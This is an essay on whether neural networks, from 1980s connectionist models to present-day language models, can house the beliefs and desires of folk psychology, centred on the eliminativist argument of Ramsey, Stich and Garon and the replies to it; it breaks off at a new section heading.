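# Neural Networks and the Concepts of Everyday Psychology: Whether Independent Motivation Can Close the Gap

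## Neural networks, distributed representations and everyday psychology

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units that pass numbers to one another along connections of varying strength. Connectionism, the movement in cognitive science that uses such networks to explain human mental abilities, rose to prominence in the 1980s. Everyday psychology instead explains what people do by what they believe and want. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how the two kinds of explanation fit together. Some philosophers hold that if the mind is a network of a certain sort, then there are no beliefs, a view called eliminativism. Others, including some psychologists, hold that a network explains nothing about the mind until its mechanisms are independently motivated, meaning that some reason supports them other than the fact that they yield the right outputs.

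### Beliefs, desires and symbolic programs

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires, intentions and similar states. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, John goes into the kitchen because he wants a beer and believes there is one in the refrigerator. Neither state explains the trip alone, since he would have gone down to the cellar if he had believed the beer was there, and stayed where he was if he had not wanted one. The explanation therefore depends on what the belief is about (its content) and on the belief being a separate state from the desire it combines with. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes because they are attitudes, such as believing or wanting, towards a content that a sentence can express.

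Philosophers disagree about whether this practice commits anyone to a view about what is inside the head. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many treat John's belief as a brain state that contains symbols for beer and for a refrigerator. Others doubt that folk psychology is a theory at all, which would make it much harder to refute with a discovery about networks. Arguments from networks to the conclusion that beliefs don't exist mostly threaten the first view.

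Symbolic computer programs suit that first group well. From the late 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built programs that store symbolic expressions and transform them by explicit rules, and they later proposed that any system capable of general intelligent action must work in this way. Their program LT modelled logical deduction. Green (2001) points out in *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science* that one can identify the part of LT that turns "if p then q" into "not p, or q". It replaces the conditional sign with "or" and puts a negation in front of p. On this approach the expressions model beliefs and desires, the symbols inside them model concepts, and the rules model processes such as inference and memory. It is clear what each part of the program models, though one may well doubt that people reason as LT does.

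The weaknesses of these programs were a large part of the appeal of networks. Green mentions that symbolic programs tend to crash when information is incomplete, need an elaborate conceptual framework before they can learn a new domain, and generalise badly to situations their programmers did not foresee.

### A network of five units

Green illustrates the alternative with a network small enough to calculate by hand. It has two input units, A and B, two hidden units, C and D, and one output unit, E. Each unit has an activation (its current level of activity), and each connection has a weight (its strength). The weights are 0.5 from A to C, 0.4 from A to D, 0.3 from B to C, 0.2 from B to D, 1.5 from C to E and 0.8 from D to E.

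Let A be 1 and B be 0. A hidden unit multiplies each activation that reaches it by the weight of the connection and adds up the results:

- C = (1)(0.5) + (0)(0.3) = 0.5
- D = (1)(0.4) + (0)(0.2) = 0.4
- input to E = (0.5)(1.5) + (0.4)(0.8) = 1.07

E takes the value 1 if it receives more than its threshold of 1.0, and 0 otherwise, so here it turns on. The same weights determine what happens for every other input.

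| A | B | C | D | Input to E | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.07 | on |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.61 | off |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.68 | on |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |

In this network, E is on exactly when A is on. Suppose that A stands for "there is a beer in the refrigerator" and E for "go to the kitchen". It is hard to say that either C or D holds the belief that a beer in the refrigerator makes the kitchen worth a visit, because when only A is switched on, C supplies 0.75 and D supplies 0.32, and neither is enough to turn E on by itself. The belief is no easier to find in a single weight. Even lowering the weight from A to D from 0.4 to 0.3 reduces the total to 0.99, which turns E off. All four weights on the paths from A to E matter, and two of them also carry whatever comes from B. No part of the network corresponds to the true statement that E is on when A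 is on.

Of course this is a toy, with weights that Green picked to show the arithmetic. In larger networks the weights come from training. A modeller starts with random weights and a set of examples, each of which pairs an input with the correct output. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* sets out a simple error-correcting rule, the delta rule, for the connection from an input unit i to an output unit u:

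change in weight = learning rate × (desired activation of u − actual activation of u) × activation of i

If u should have been 1 but was 0, while i was 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1. If i was 0, the weight stays the same, because that connection did not contribute to the error. The procedure runs through the examples many times, usually changing the weights in small steps.

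The delta rule needs a desired activation for u, and nobody can specify one for a hidden unit. Backpropagation solves this by calculating how much each hidden unit contributed to the total error at the output and adjusting the weights leading into that unit accordingly. Hidden units are necessary because without them no set of weights lets a network compute even "p or q but not both". Units whose values nobody specified therefore do much of the computation, a point Smolensky (1988) makes about learning networks in general in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*. On his account, the knowledge of such a system lies in its weights, which play the role of the program in a conventional computer.

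### Local and distributed codes

In a localist network, every unit has a clear meaning, such as a letter or a word. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, compares this with other codes, using an example of coloured shapes from earlier work in neuroscience. Four colours and four shapes make sixteen kinds of object. A purely local code uses sixteen units, one for each kind, such as red circles. A more compact code uses eight, four for the colours and four for the shapes, and a red circle turns on "red" and "circle" together. Four units are enough if each kind of object gets its own pattern of on and off, just as four binary digits can number sixteen things. A red circle might be 0110 and a red square 1001. In the four-unit code, the first unit has no clear meaning by itself, because it is on for eight of the sixteen kinds of object, and those eight need have nothing in common.

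The four-unit code is fully distributed because each representation is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many representations. The eight-unit code is a mixed case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar network, which classifies animals by features such as hooves and fangs, as distributed at the level of the whole animal but local at the level of the feature. The claim that a network has no part for the concept "red" requires full distribution, since the eight-unit code has such a part.

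Training tends to produce the strong kind of distributed representation in hidden layers. NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in 1987, learned to pronounce written English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that analysis of its hidden layer found two characteristic patterns of activity across all the hidden units, one for vowels and one for consonants, but no single unit for either category.

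That finding should temper Green's claim that the activity of the hidden units in his own network, LOGINET2, cannot be characterised in logical terms at all. He trained the network on 80% of the standard transformations of propositional logic, and it then performed the remaining 20% correctly without further training. His claim may well be true of individual units, but NETtalk suggests that one would have to examine the patterns of activity across the whole layer before concluding that it is true of them too.

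### Two senses of superposition

LOGINET2 is also an example of superposed storage, the storage of many items in the same weights. The process that turns conditionals into disjunctions also turns "and" into "or" by De Morgan's laws, so no set of weights belongs to one rule. A conventional computer keeps separate pieces of information in separate memory registers, so a programmer can erase one without affecting the others. In a network, learning something new adjusts weights that earlier learning also depends on, and in many networks this can erase the earlier learning. Superposed storage casts doubt on propositional modularity, the claim that beliefs are functionally discrete, have meaning, and cause behaviour and other beliefs.

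More recently, researchers who study the insides of trained networks have used the word "superposition" for something else. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues treat a feature, such as a property of the input, as a direction in the space of a layer's possible activity. They say a layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, and so more than it has units. They showed this in small artificial networks and were cautious about how far it applied to real ones.

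Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case, two features that share one number. Call the number h. The presence of feature 1 adds 1 to h, and the presence of feature 2 subtracts 1. To read the features back, take a positive h to mean that feature 1 is present and a negative h to mean that feature 2 is. This goes wrong only when both are present at once, since they then cancel and h is zero. If each feature independently has a probability p of being present, the share of its variance that the reading rule accounts for is

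1 − p/(1 − p)

For features that appear in one of every hundred inputs, this is about 99%. A linear reading rule, which can only multiply h by one constant and add another, never exceeds 50%, however rare the features are. Sharing therefore loses little when features are rare, but only if the reading rule is nonlinear.

Superposed storage concerns how many items share the weights, while superposition in the newer sense concerns how many features share a layer's activity. One can occur without the other, since a layer with fewer features than units may still feed into weights that hold many rules at once. A unit that responds to several features does not prove that its layer is in superposition. If two units each represent one feature and the code is rotated by 45 degrees, both units respond to both features. But as Shi and colleagues observe, the feature directions are still at right angles,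 and rotating back restores the original code.

### Smolensky's level between concepts and neurons

Smolensky describes a trade-off between the complexity of a system's meanings and the complexity of its operations. A symbolic program uses roughly one symbol per concept and gets its power from complex operations on those symbols. A unit in a neural network can do little more than add up its weighted inputs and apply a simple function to the sum. Because these operations are so simple, he argues, each concept must be a complex pattern of activity over many units, and each unit must take part in many such patterns.

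Smolensky's example is a network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained in 1986 to produce the past tense of English verbs. People describe the task in terms of words such as "go" and "went". The network's units stand for phonetic details such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", and "go" is represented by a pattern across many of these units. Smolensky calls this more detailed level subconceptual and places it between the levels of concepts and neurons. Its processing is closer to the brain's, because many continuous quantities change at once and adjustable connections hold the knowledge. It still differs from the brain in many ways. For example, neurons have positions in space, send discrete signals over long distances and use many types of signal, whereas the units of a typical network have no location and exchange one type of graded number. The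 meanings of the units are closer to concepts, largely because modellers take the features that units represent from existing theories of the task.

On this view, beliefs and rules are not fictions. Smolensky compares symbolic and network models to classical and quantum mechanics, in that descriptions in terms of concepts are approximately true, while exact laws hold only at the level below. This conclusion is much milder than eliminativism, though it starts from the same facts about networks.

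Smolensky said explicitly that he was formulating a hypothesis, not arguing for its scientific merits, and he thought a serious empirical assessment was probably at least a decade away. He also granted that there was no general answer to which features the units represent. This seems to me the weak point, because a level of description needs something to describe, and Green complains that nobody has said what in the mind or brain a unit stands for. There is some evidence that patterns of activity are better candidates than individual units. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that networks that start from different random weights often learn a task equally well and divide up the space of hidden activity in similar ways, even though their individual units and weights differ widely. This does not settle whether brains divide it up in that way too.

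### Language models, probes and interventions

A present-day language model is the same kind of machine, but far larger. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. A stack of layers transforms these vectors using learned weights and simple functions, and information from earlier tokens flows into the vectors of later ones. The last step gives a probability for each possible next token, and training adjusts the weights by backpropagation to improve these predictions. It is no easier to say which weight holds a belief when there are billions of weights than when there are six. The activity of a layer at any moment is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. Connectionists were already studying their networks this way around 1990, when Jeffrey Elman trained small networks to predict the next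 word and found that the points for nouns lay near one another, at some distance from those for verbs.

Researchers now have two main ways of finding out what information such activity carries. One is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off a network's internal activity. They might record the activity for many sentences, label each sentence as past or present tense, train the classifier on some of the recordings and test it on the rest. If the probe succeeds, the information is there in a readable form, but this doesn't show that the network has a feature for it. As Olah points out, a probe for "red" would succeed on the sixteen-unit code for coloured shapes by adding up the units for red objects, although it is odd to say that the code has a feature for red. A probe can also fail when the information is there. A linear probe does badly on the two features that share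 one number, although both can be recovered by other means.

An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's internal activity or weights that researchers make to see what the changed part does. In Green's network, with A on and B off, setting D to zero cuts the input to E from 1.07 to 0.75, and E turns off. D therefore affects the output, which no probe could have shown. But the experiment does not establish what D stands for, or whether it stands for anything.

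Two questions remain, and they matter as much for language models as for the networks of the 1980s. Do a network's units, weights or patterns of activity correspond to the beliefs and concepts of folk psychology? If they do not, what besides the network's correct answers justifies using them to explain the mind?

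## Can a network hold one belief separately from another?

Philosophers have debated one argument from networks to eliminativism more than any other. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, treat folk psychology as a theory and beliefs as things that the theory posits. Their argument has three premises:

1. Folk psychology is committed to propositional modularity, and so to beliefs that are functionally discrete.
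2. Some networks store many propositions without any discrete part or state for each one.
3. The difference between such networks and folk psychology is deep enough that accepting the networks would mean giving up beliefs, and not just correcting some opinions about them.

Ramsey and colleagues conclude that if networks of this sort give the best account of human memory, there are no beliefs. They do not argue that memory does work this way, and they thought it too early to tell. They also point out that anyone who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs can take the argument as a reason to reject such networks as models of the mind. Stich had already connected such networks with the denial of beliefs in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a short commentary on Smolensky's paper.

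### Henry, Alice and Clouseau

Three everyday cases support the premise about folk psychology. In the simplest, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but nothing else. This is a sensible thing to say about someone. Ramsey and colleagues accept that nobody could believe the keys are in the refrigerator without knowing something about keys and refrigerators, and that acquiring this belief often leads a person to further conclusions, such as that the keys are not in his jacket. They claim only that, once the background knowledge is in place, one belief can come or go while the others stay.

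Egan (1995) qualifies even that in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, observing that everyday practice counts beliefs very finely. By her reasoning, Henry has also lost the belief that the keys are in a kitchen appliance, so he has lost at least two beliefs. She still grants that folk psychology is committed to something like propositional modularity.

Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she believes she can do either at her office. She goes to the office. She may have gone only because she wanted to talk to her assistant, even though wanting to send e-mail would have been enough on its own. On the everyday view, there is a fact about which desire led her to go, and one would have to find out which it was.

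The butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to infer that the butler is lying. He may have used either belief or both, and again people assume that there is a fact about which he used.

Henry's case concerns whether a person can gain or lose a single belief on its own. The cases of Alice and Clouseau concern whether one belief can have an effect while another, equally relevant belief has none. A network might allow only one of these, and much of the later dispute depends on distinguishing them.

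Ramsey and colleagues also argue that the generalisations of everyday psychology sort people by the content of their beliefs. For example, people who see a dog nearby typically come to believe that there is a dog nearby, and people who believe that snow delays the train will expect a delay when they learn that it has snowed. "Believes that dogs have fur" is therefore what philosophers call a projectable predicate, meaning it belongs in law-like generalisations because the things it applies to form a real kind.

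Older models of memory easily keep beliefs separate. In the semantic networks that Allan Collins and Ross Quillian developed, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A modeller can delete one node without changing the rest. A search may also finish without activating the node for "cats have paws", in which case that memory played no part in it.

### A network for sixteen propositions

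The premise about networks applies only to those that meet three conditions. The information must be spread widely across the weights and biases (a bias is a number that a unit adds to its total input, and is set during training along with the weights). The individual hidden units must have no natural interpretation as symbols. And the modeller must offer the network as an account of thinking itself, because an account only of how the brain carries out some symbolic process does not compete with folk psychology.

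To illustrate, Ramsey and colleagues built Network A, which has sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, as is usual, it has 68 weights and five biases. Each input is a string of sixteen binary digits, eight for the subject of a sentence and eight for what the sentence says about it. "Dogs have fur", for example, is 11000011 followed by 00001111. The researchers trained the network by backpropagation on ten true propositions and six false ones, until the output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. The table gives the codes and the training set, with a dash for combinations that were not used in training.

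| | Code | Dogs (11000011) | Cats (11001100) | Fish (11110000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| have fur | 00001111 | true | true | – |
| have paws | 00110011 | true | true | – |
| have fleas | 00111111 | true | true | false |
| have legs | 00111100 | true | – | false |
| have scales | 00110000 | false | – | true |
| have fins | 00001100 | false | false | true |
| have gills | 00000011 | – | false | true |

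When the network receives "dogs have fur", the four hidden units take activations of 21, 75, 73 and 12, apparently in hundredths. All four units feed the output, and the weights that produce these activations also help produce the answers to the other fifteen questions. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a causal role in an answer.

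Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way with one more proposition, "fish have eggs". In a semantic network, one could point to the added node. But the weights of A and B differ in many places, and none of these differences is the belief that fish have eggs. Both networks encode that dogs have fur, and indefinitely many others could be trained to do so. Ramsey and colleagues argue that, described in terms of units and weights, these networks have nothing law-like in common and form only a "chaotically disjunctive set". If so, believing that dogs have fur is not a real kind for a connectionist psychologist.

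If Networks A and B started from different random weights, they would have differed widely even with identical training sets, so the differences between them do not show what it takes to add a belief. A more informative test would have been to train Network A further on the seventeenth proposition and see which of its other answers changed.

The sixteen propositions are also odd in that one rule gives all their answers. As the table shows, propositions whose feature code has four or more 1s are true if they are about dogs or cats and false if they are about fish, and the reverse holds when the code has two 1s. Two hidden units are enough to apply this rule. One turns on for dogs or cats when the feature code has at least four 1s, and the other turns on for fish when it has at most three. The rule also covers "fish have eggs", whose feature code has three 1s.

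Network A may or may not have found this shortcut, but its answers to new cases are consistent with it. Ramsey and colleagues report that it answered "true" to "cats have legs" and "false" to "cats have scales", neither of which was in its training, and the rule gives the same answers. A network that uses the rule has learned one generalisation, so it would be surprising if it had a separate part for each of the sixteen beliefs. A person who answered sixteen questions from one general belief would not have sixteen separate parts either. A list of unrelated facts, such as telephone numbers, would have tested the premise better, because no rule could replace the individual items.

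Ramsey and colleagues would probably be unmoved. Critics had told them that such small networks would not scale up to thousands of propositions and could not learn a new fact without massive retraining, whereas Henry needs to be told only once where the keys are. They replied that they were defending a claim about what follows if memory is such a network, which can be true even if memory is not. That is logically correct, but it makes the argument less interesting, because the conclusion matters only if memory might really be a network of this sort. People's ability to learn a fact after being told once is some evidence that it isn't.

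### Where the beliefs might be

A word processor may scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, so that nobody could find it by glancing at the memory. Someone who knew the system could still erase that sentence and leave the rest of the text untouched. Networks may also have discrete beliefs that are hard to spot. Ramsey and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out and that such a discovery would seriously undermine their argument. However, they think it is up to their critics to show that such beliefs are likely and not merely possible.

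Some critics proposed that a network's belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activity over its hidden units when it receives that proposition. Each proposition has its own pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answer that beliefs last. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, although they probably haven't thought about it today. But a network has only one pattern of activity at a time, and the pattern for a proposition is present only while the network is processing that proposition.

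Ramsey and colleagues use the Clouseau example to argue against identifying the belief with the network's disposition to produce that pattern. A disposition can last while nothing is happening, just as sugar is soluble while it sits in the bowl. A network may also be disposed to react in one way to a proposition about the train and in another to a proposition about the hotel. But because the same weights underlie both dispositions, Ramsey and colleagues see no way to say that one helped to produce a conclusion about the butler while the other stayed idle.

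Egan fairly criticizes the demand behind these replies that a single kind of state serve as both the lasting belief and the belief in use. Symbolic models do not meet this demand either. People have far too many lasting beliefs for each to have its own stored sentence, so defenders of these models treat many of them as dispositions too. They have not explained how such a disposition comes to play a part in a train of thought.

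Smolensky's answer, published in 1995, was that Ramsey and colleagues had looked at networks in the wrong way. A long list of weights and activations reveals no beliefs, but one can also treat the weights or the activations as coordinates in a space, and then regions of that space correspond to particular beliefs. Green's network of five units, described earlier, is small enough to show how this might work. Its six weights make it one point in a space of six dimensions. E turns on when only A is on if

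(weight A to C × weight C to E) + (weight A to D × weight D to E) > 1

Green's weights give 1.07, so they fall inside the region this inequality defines, but so do many other sets of weights that look quite different. All the networks in the region share a property that can be stated exactly in terms of weights, which is a good answer to the charge that such networks form a chaotic set.

The region also helps with Henry. In Green's network, E stays off when only B is on, because E's input is 0.61. Raising the weight from B to C from 0.3 to 0.6 brings that input to 1.06, so E turns on for B alone. The network's behavior when only A is on doesn't change. The network can therefore gain one regularity without losing another, even though both depend on the weights from C and D to E.

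Regions help less with the Clouseau case. Being in the region means being disposed to give a certain answer, and Ramsey and colleagues had already objected that dispositions do not divide into active and idle ones. Smolensky assigned causes to the level of units and weights, and explanations to the level of symbols and beliefs. He then has to say what makes an explanation that cites beliefs a good one if beliefs cause nothing.

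In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) dispute the step that matters most for the Clouseau example. They take Ramsey and colleagues to assume that when the units and connections encoding one representation are active, every other representation they encode is active too. They offer as a counterexample what Egan describes as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation.

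A network with only two weights shows how it could hold one belief separately from another. Suppose its one output unit adds up its weighted inputs, and an output of 1 means "true" and 0 means "no answer". The questions p and q have the codes (1, 1) and (1, −1). Storing an item adds half its code to the weights.

- Storing p gives the weights (0.5, 0.5).
- Storing q as well adds (0.5, −0.5), which gives (1, 0).
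- The network now answers 1 to both p and q.
- Subtracting (0.5, −0.5) restores the weights (0.5, 0.5). The answer to p is still 1, and the answer to q is now 0.

Both weights store both items, so the storage is superposed. Deleting q changes both weights, but only q is lost, as in Henry's case. When somebody asks about p, q contributes (1 × 0.5) + (1 × −0.5), which is zero. So in a sense q is present but idle, although all the weights that hold it are in use.

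The example is limited because it depends on the two codes being at right angles, and two weights have room for only two such codes. In the coding for Network A, "dogs have fur" and "dogs have paws" share six of their eight 1s, so they would interfere with each other. That network's hidden units also do more than add. The codes do pick out one way to split the weights (1, 0), which is a reply to the objection that they can be split into two parts in endless ways and that nothing in the network marks off q's share. Subtracting the share that the codes assign to q has exactly the predicted effect. Researchers can carry out this test, and the attempt to edit single facts in language models is a version of it on a much larger scale.

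Ramsey replied to Forster and Saidel that the causally discrete features of their model are not truly distributed. If that reply works against every such model, the premise about networks survives, but it risks becoming true by definition. "Distributed" would then mean "without separable causal roles", and it would be an open question whether any network that can hold a person's memories is distributed in that sense. Haybron (2000), in *The causal and explanatory role of information stored in connectionist networks*, argues that any difficulty comes from superposed storage, since a representation could be spread over many units that no other representation uses. In the example with two weights, even superposition does not by itself prevent one item from acting without the other.

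### Picking out one belief as a cause

The philosopher Andy Clark tried to identify which belief caused an action without locating that belief in a particular part of the network. Under his counterfactual test, a belief caused an action if the agent would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing there had been a crash, but would still have dialled without believing that cats have fur. The test gives the right result here, and one can apply it to a network that stores its beliefs thoroughly mixed together.

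Stich (1991), in *Do True Believers Exist?*, replies with the Clouseau example again. Suppose that Clouseau used his belief about the train and never thought of the hotel. Without that belief, he might well have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. The test then implies that the belief about the train was not a cause, even though it was the only one he used. Such cases are common, because people often have several good reasons for the same conclusion.

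This objection to the simple test is sound, but the same difficulty arises outside networks. Suppose two people throw stones at a window and the first stone breaks it. The first stone caused the break even though the second would have broken the window otherwise, and we can tell this by following the path of each stone. The question for a network is whether there is any equivalent to following the path of one belief, and a counterfactual about the final answer cannot settle that.

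Clark later moved further from treating beliefs as causes. Stich (1994) reports in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* that Clark, in his book *Associative Engines*, denied that folk psychology must treat beliefs and desires as "straightforwardly causally potent". Clark followed Daniel Dennett, who holds that anything really has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it lets us predict its behaviour reliably and extensively. Citing a belief can then explain an action without describing the detailed mechanism, just as saying that a match was struck explains why it lit.

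Dennett's view seems too generous, since it might treat as believers a robot that looks up every response in an enormous table, or a body that Martians steer from a distance. Clark therefore added that a believer must be able to judge that it has misapplied a concept, and must sometimes have conscious experiences that involve the concept. Stich doubts that his cat could ever make that judgment, but he reports that his family would insist that the cat has beliefs.

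One can also defend beliefs as causes in the full sense. The philosopher Stephen Yablo argues that a cause must be proportional to its effect, neither too specific nor too general. If a bridge falls because a bolt snaps suddenly, "the bolt snapped" is too general, since a slow break would have done no harm. "The steel bolt snapped suddenly" is too specific, since a zinc bolt would have done the same damage. Critics of the eliminativist argument have applied Yablo's four conditions to the mind, using a person who decides to pour milk from a pitcher:

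- *Adequacy.* Even in a situation where the cause is absent, it is true that the effect would have followed if the cause had been there. The decision meets this condition, because in normal circumstances a person who decided to pour would pour.
- *Enoughness.* The effect needs nothing more specific than the cause. The decision passes. The exact state of the brain at that moment fails, because many slightly different states could have realised the same decision, and the milk would still have flowed.
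- *Contingency.* Without the cause, the effect would not have happened. If there had been no decision, nobody would have poured the milk.
- *Requirement.* Nothing less specific than the cause would have been sufficient. Merely thinking about the pitcher would not have emptied it.

The decision is thus a better candidate for the cause of the pouring than the brain state that realises it. Which candidate is better depends on the effect being explained. If neuroscientists had a machine that responded only to that exact brain state, the brain state would be the better candidate for the cause of the machine's response. The decision would not be adequate, since the same decision in a slightly different brain would not have triggered the machine. For networks, the account implies that a belief can be the proper cause of an action, while a particular set of weights and activations is the proper cause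 of some more detailed effect.

This answers anyone who thinks that the network as a whole does all the causing and leaves none for beliefs, but it does not answer Ramsey and colleagues on their central case. Yablo's conditions compare a belief with the physical state that realises it, whereas the question about Clouseau is which of two beliefs led to his conclusion. The contingency condition is also very close to Clark's test and fails in the same situation, because Clouseau would have reached his conclusion even without the belief about the train. The account also assumes that there is a belief for the network to realise, which eliminativists deny.

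### What folk psychology is committed to

Egan's objection is the most careful of those that concern folk psychology. She accepts that people treat beliefs as internal causes of behaviour, so she cannot simply agree with Dennett that beliefs are patterns in what people do. But she denies that people have any view about how these causes are realised. On this reading, which she calls minimalist, folk psychology contains generalisations such as that someone who wants p and believes that doing A is the only way to get it will, other things being equal, do A. These generalisations do not refer to stored sentences, units or neurons.

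Her evidence comes from psychology. Children can attribute beliefs, desires and intentions by the age of six or seven, but nothing suggests that they have an opinion by then about whether discrete structures realise these states. Adults agree to a striking degree about what other people believe, though they know little or nothing about what beliefs are made of. Research on how people explain one another's successes and failures shows that they treat beliefs and fears as causes, but it does not show that they share any picture of the mechanism.

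If Egan is right, the lack of a discrete part for each belief does not conflict with folk psychology. A state can be discrete and causally active at one level of description even if the structure that realises it has no special place in the theory of the level below. Her example is the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which has a distinct role in genetics, although she says the complex structure that realises it has no such role in biochemistry. This is a poor example, because well before 1995 biologists had traced the disease to one changed letter in the DNA of a haemoglobin gene, which is about as discrete as a structure can be. A traffic jam would be a better example, because it can make someone late even though traffic jams are not part of any law about engines and brakes.

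Folk psychology could still be false on her reading, but only in strange circumstances. If Martians moved most people's bodies by remote control, those people's own beliefs and desires would not be causing their behaviour. She points out that courts already recognise something like this condition, since they would not convict a person of murder if a hypnotist had made them kill.

Corbi (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, raises a different objection to the premise. He denies that folk psychology treats beliefs as basically discrete, and argues that a belief's identity depends moderately on other beliefs, which still leaves some discreteness. That is probably true of Henry, who needs a lot of background knowledge to have any belief about his keys. But Ramsey and colleagues had already allowed for this, and their argument may require only moderate discreteness.

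Martin Davies makes a related argument about concepts. Someone who knows that Oscar is a bachelor and that Elmer is a bachelor can infer that both are unmarried. Davies holds that, according to common sense, the same inner state, the person's grasp of the concept of a bachelor, must be at work in both inferences. Distributed networks often have no such state. In Smolensky's example, the patterns of activity for coffee in a cup and coffee in a jar have only a family resemblance. Egan replies that people believe in a common ability but have no opinion about what underlies it, and that Davies has read the design of a symbolic computer into common sense. Clark likewise holds that people think of having a concept as having a collection of skills, which may have no single mechanism behind them.

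Egan's minimalism deals well with Henry, but it is less convincing about Alice. If only one of Alice's desires moved her, as people assume, something must make that true, and it can hardly be her behaviour, which is the same either way. Egan suggests that a network's learning history and weights could explain its lasting beliefs, and that its current activity could explain the beliefs at work in a particular episode. This is a reasonable place to look for the difference, but it is only a suggestion. If nothing in Alice's head corresponded to the difference between the two desires, the everyday assumption about her would be false, whatever people think about mechanisms. So folk psychology may include no claims about how a mind is built and still rule out some ways of building it.

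By 1994 Stich had come to think that philosophers on all sides, including himself, had been answering this question by reflection alone. Psychologists discovered people's surprising and often mistaken ideas about how objects move only by testing people, and there is no reason to expect that people's ideas about the mind are easier to find by reflection. He called for serious empirical work if the existence of beliefs really depended on what ordinary people think about them. But he doubted that it did, and referred to his reply to Clark and Smolensky, written with Ted Warfield.

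### Phlogiston, planets and beliefs

Even if folk psychology is wrong about beliefs in just the way that Ramsey and colleagues describe, it does not follow that there are no beliefs. Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, and Copernicus gave a better account of the same objects. By contrast, when a better theory of combustion replaced the phlogiston theory, chemists concluded that phlogiston, the substance that burning bodies were supposed to release, did not exist.

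Ramsey and colleagues call a change of theory ontologically conservative if the new theory keeps the things the old one posited or identifies them with something else, and ontologically radical if it does not. Physicists kept temperature by identifying it with the average kinetic energy of molecules, but they dropped caloric, the elastic fluid that earlier theorists had identified with heat. Ramsey and colleagues admit that nobody has a general rule for telling the two kinds of change apart. They advise looking for something in the new theory that could be identified with the old posit. If everything in the new theory seems deeply different from the old posit, the change is radical. Since nobody can measure how deep a difference is, they accept that the result is "bound to be a judgment call".

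Their own example of temperature casts doubt on their judgment about beliefs. No molecule or group of molecules in a gas holds its temperature. Temperature depends on all the molecules at once, and so does pressure. Yet if a pressure sensor controls a valve, an engineer can say that the valve opened because of the gas's pressure and not its temperature. So quantities that share all their parts can still be real and have different effects. The lack of a discrete part for each belief is therefore no sign of a radical change. It would count against beliefs if no measurable property of the whole network could play the same role, but Network A does not show this.

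A year after the paper appeared, Stich had lost confidence in the inference that if a theory is false, the things it posits do not exist. He saw that eliminativists often assume that a term in a theory refers to whatever fits all or nearly all of what the theory says about it. On this view, if folk psychology is largely wrong about beliefs, nothing fits and "belief" refers to nothing. But a strict version of the view would imply that almost nothing posited by any theory exists, since most theories contain at least a few errors.

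William Lycan prefers the view that a history of use, going back to a word's introduction, links the word to a thing. "Belief" would then refer to some information-bearing inner state, even if common sense is wrong about most of its properties. Ramsey and colleagues objected in 1990 that by this standard phlogiston exists too, since one could say it was oxygen all along and chemists were very wrong about it. They thought the right theory must lie somewhere in between.

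Stich now called that response a mistake because he no longer believed there was a right theory of reference to find. Philosophers test theories of reference against intuitions. For example, if tall tales about some ordinary man grew into the biblical story of Jonah, most people would say that "Jonah" refers to him, even if someone else really did survive inside a great fish. On Stich's view, a theory of reference can therefore only describe the assumptions behind such intuitions, and those assumptions may not cover every case. When he asked people to imagine that a theory was wrong about one point after another, most eventually had no clear view about whether its terms still referred to anything. If folk psychology is as wrong as eliminativists think, then "there are no beliefs" may be neither true nor false. Stich acknowledged that this is an empirical claim and that he didn't have enough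 data to support it.

Stich also argued that the answer, if there were one, would not matter much. The historical links that join "Rebecca" to his daughter, "water" to water and "quark" to quarks have little in common except that they seem intuitively right. One could define many similar relations between words and things. Under some of them, "believes that p" would apply to many people even if it applied to nobody under the ordinary relation. He saw no reason to care which relation matches our intuitions.

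This last argument goes too far. Chemists learned something important when they found that nothing leaves a burning body in the way phlogiston was supposed to, and they can state this finding without a theory of reference. Similarly, one can ask whether anything in the head carries the information that the hotel is closed, lasts for years, and only sometimes contributes to a conclusion. That question has an answer whatever "belief" refers to.

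The premise about theory change is the weakest of the three, because it could fail even if the other two were true. If human memory had no states that could act separately, folk psychology would be seriously wrong, since many everyday claims like those about Alice would be false, or neither definitely true nor definitely false. But people would still learn that dogs have fur, remember it for years and act on it, and the states that made this possible would resemble beliefs far more than oxygen resembles phlogiston. The premise about networks is stronger but unproven, since it rests on a failure to find separable states in a very small network whose task hardly required them. As for the premise about folk psychology, the cases of Alice and Clouseau show that people expect their reasons to be separable causes, but not that they expect each reason to have its own location.

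## What a single unit in a network stands for

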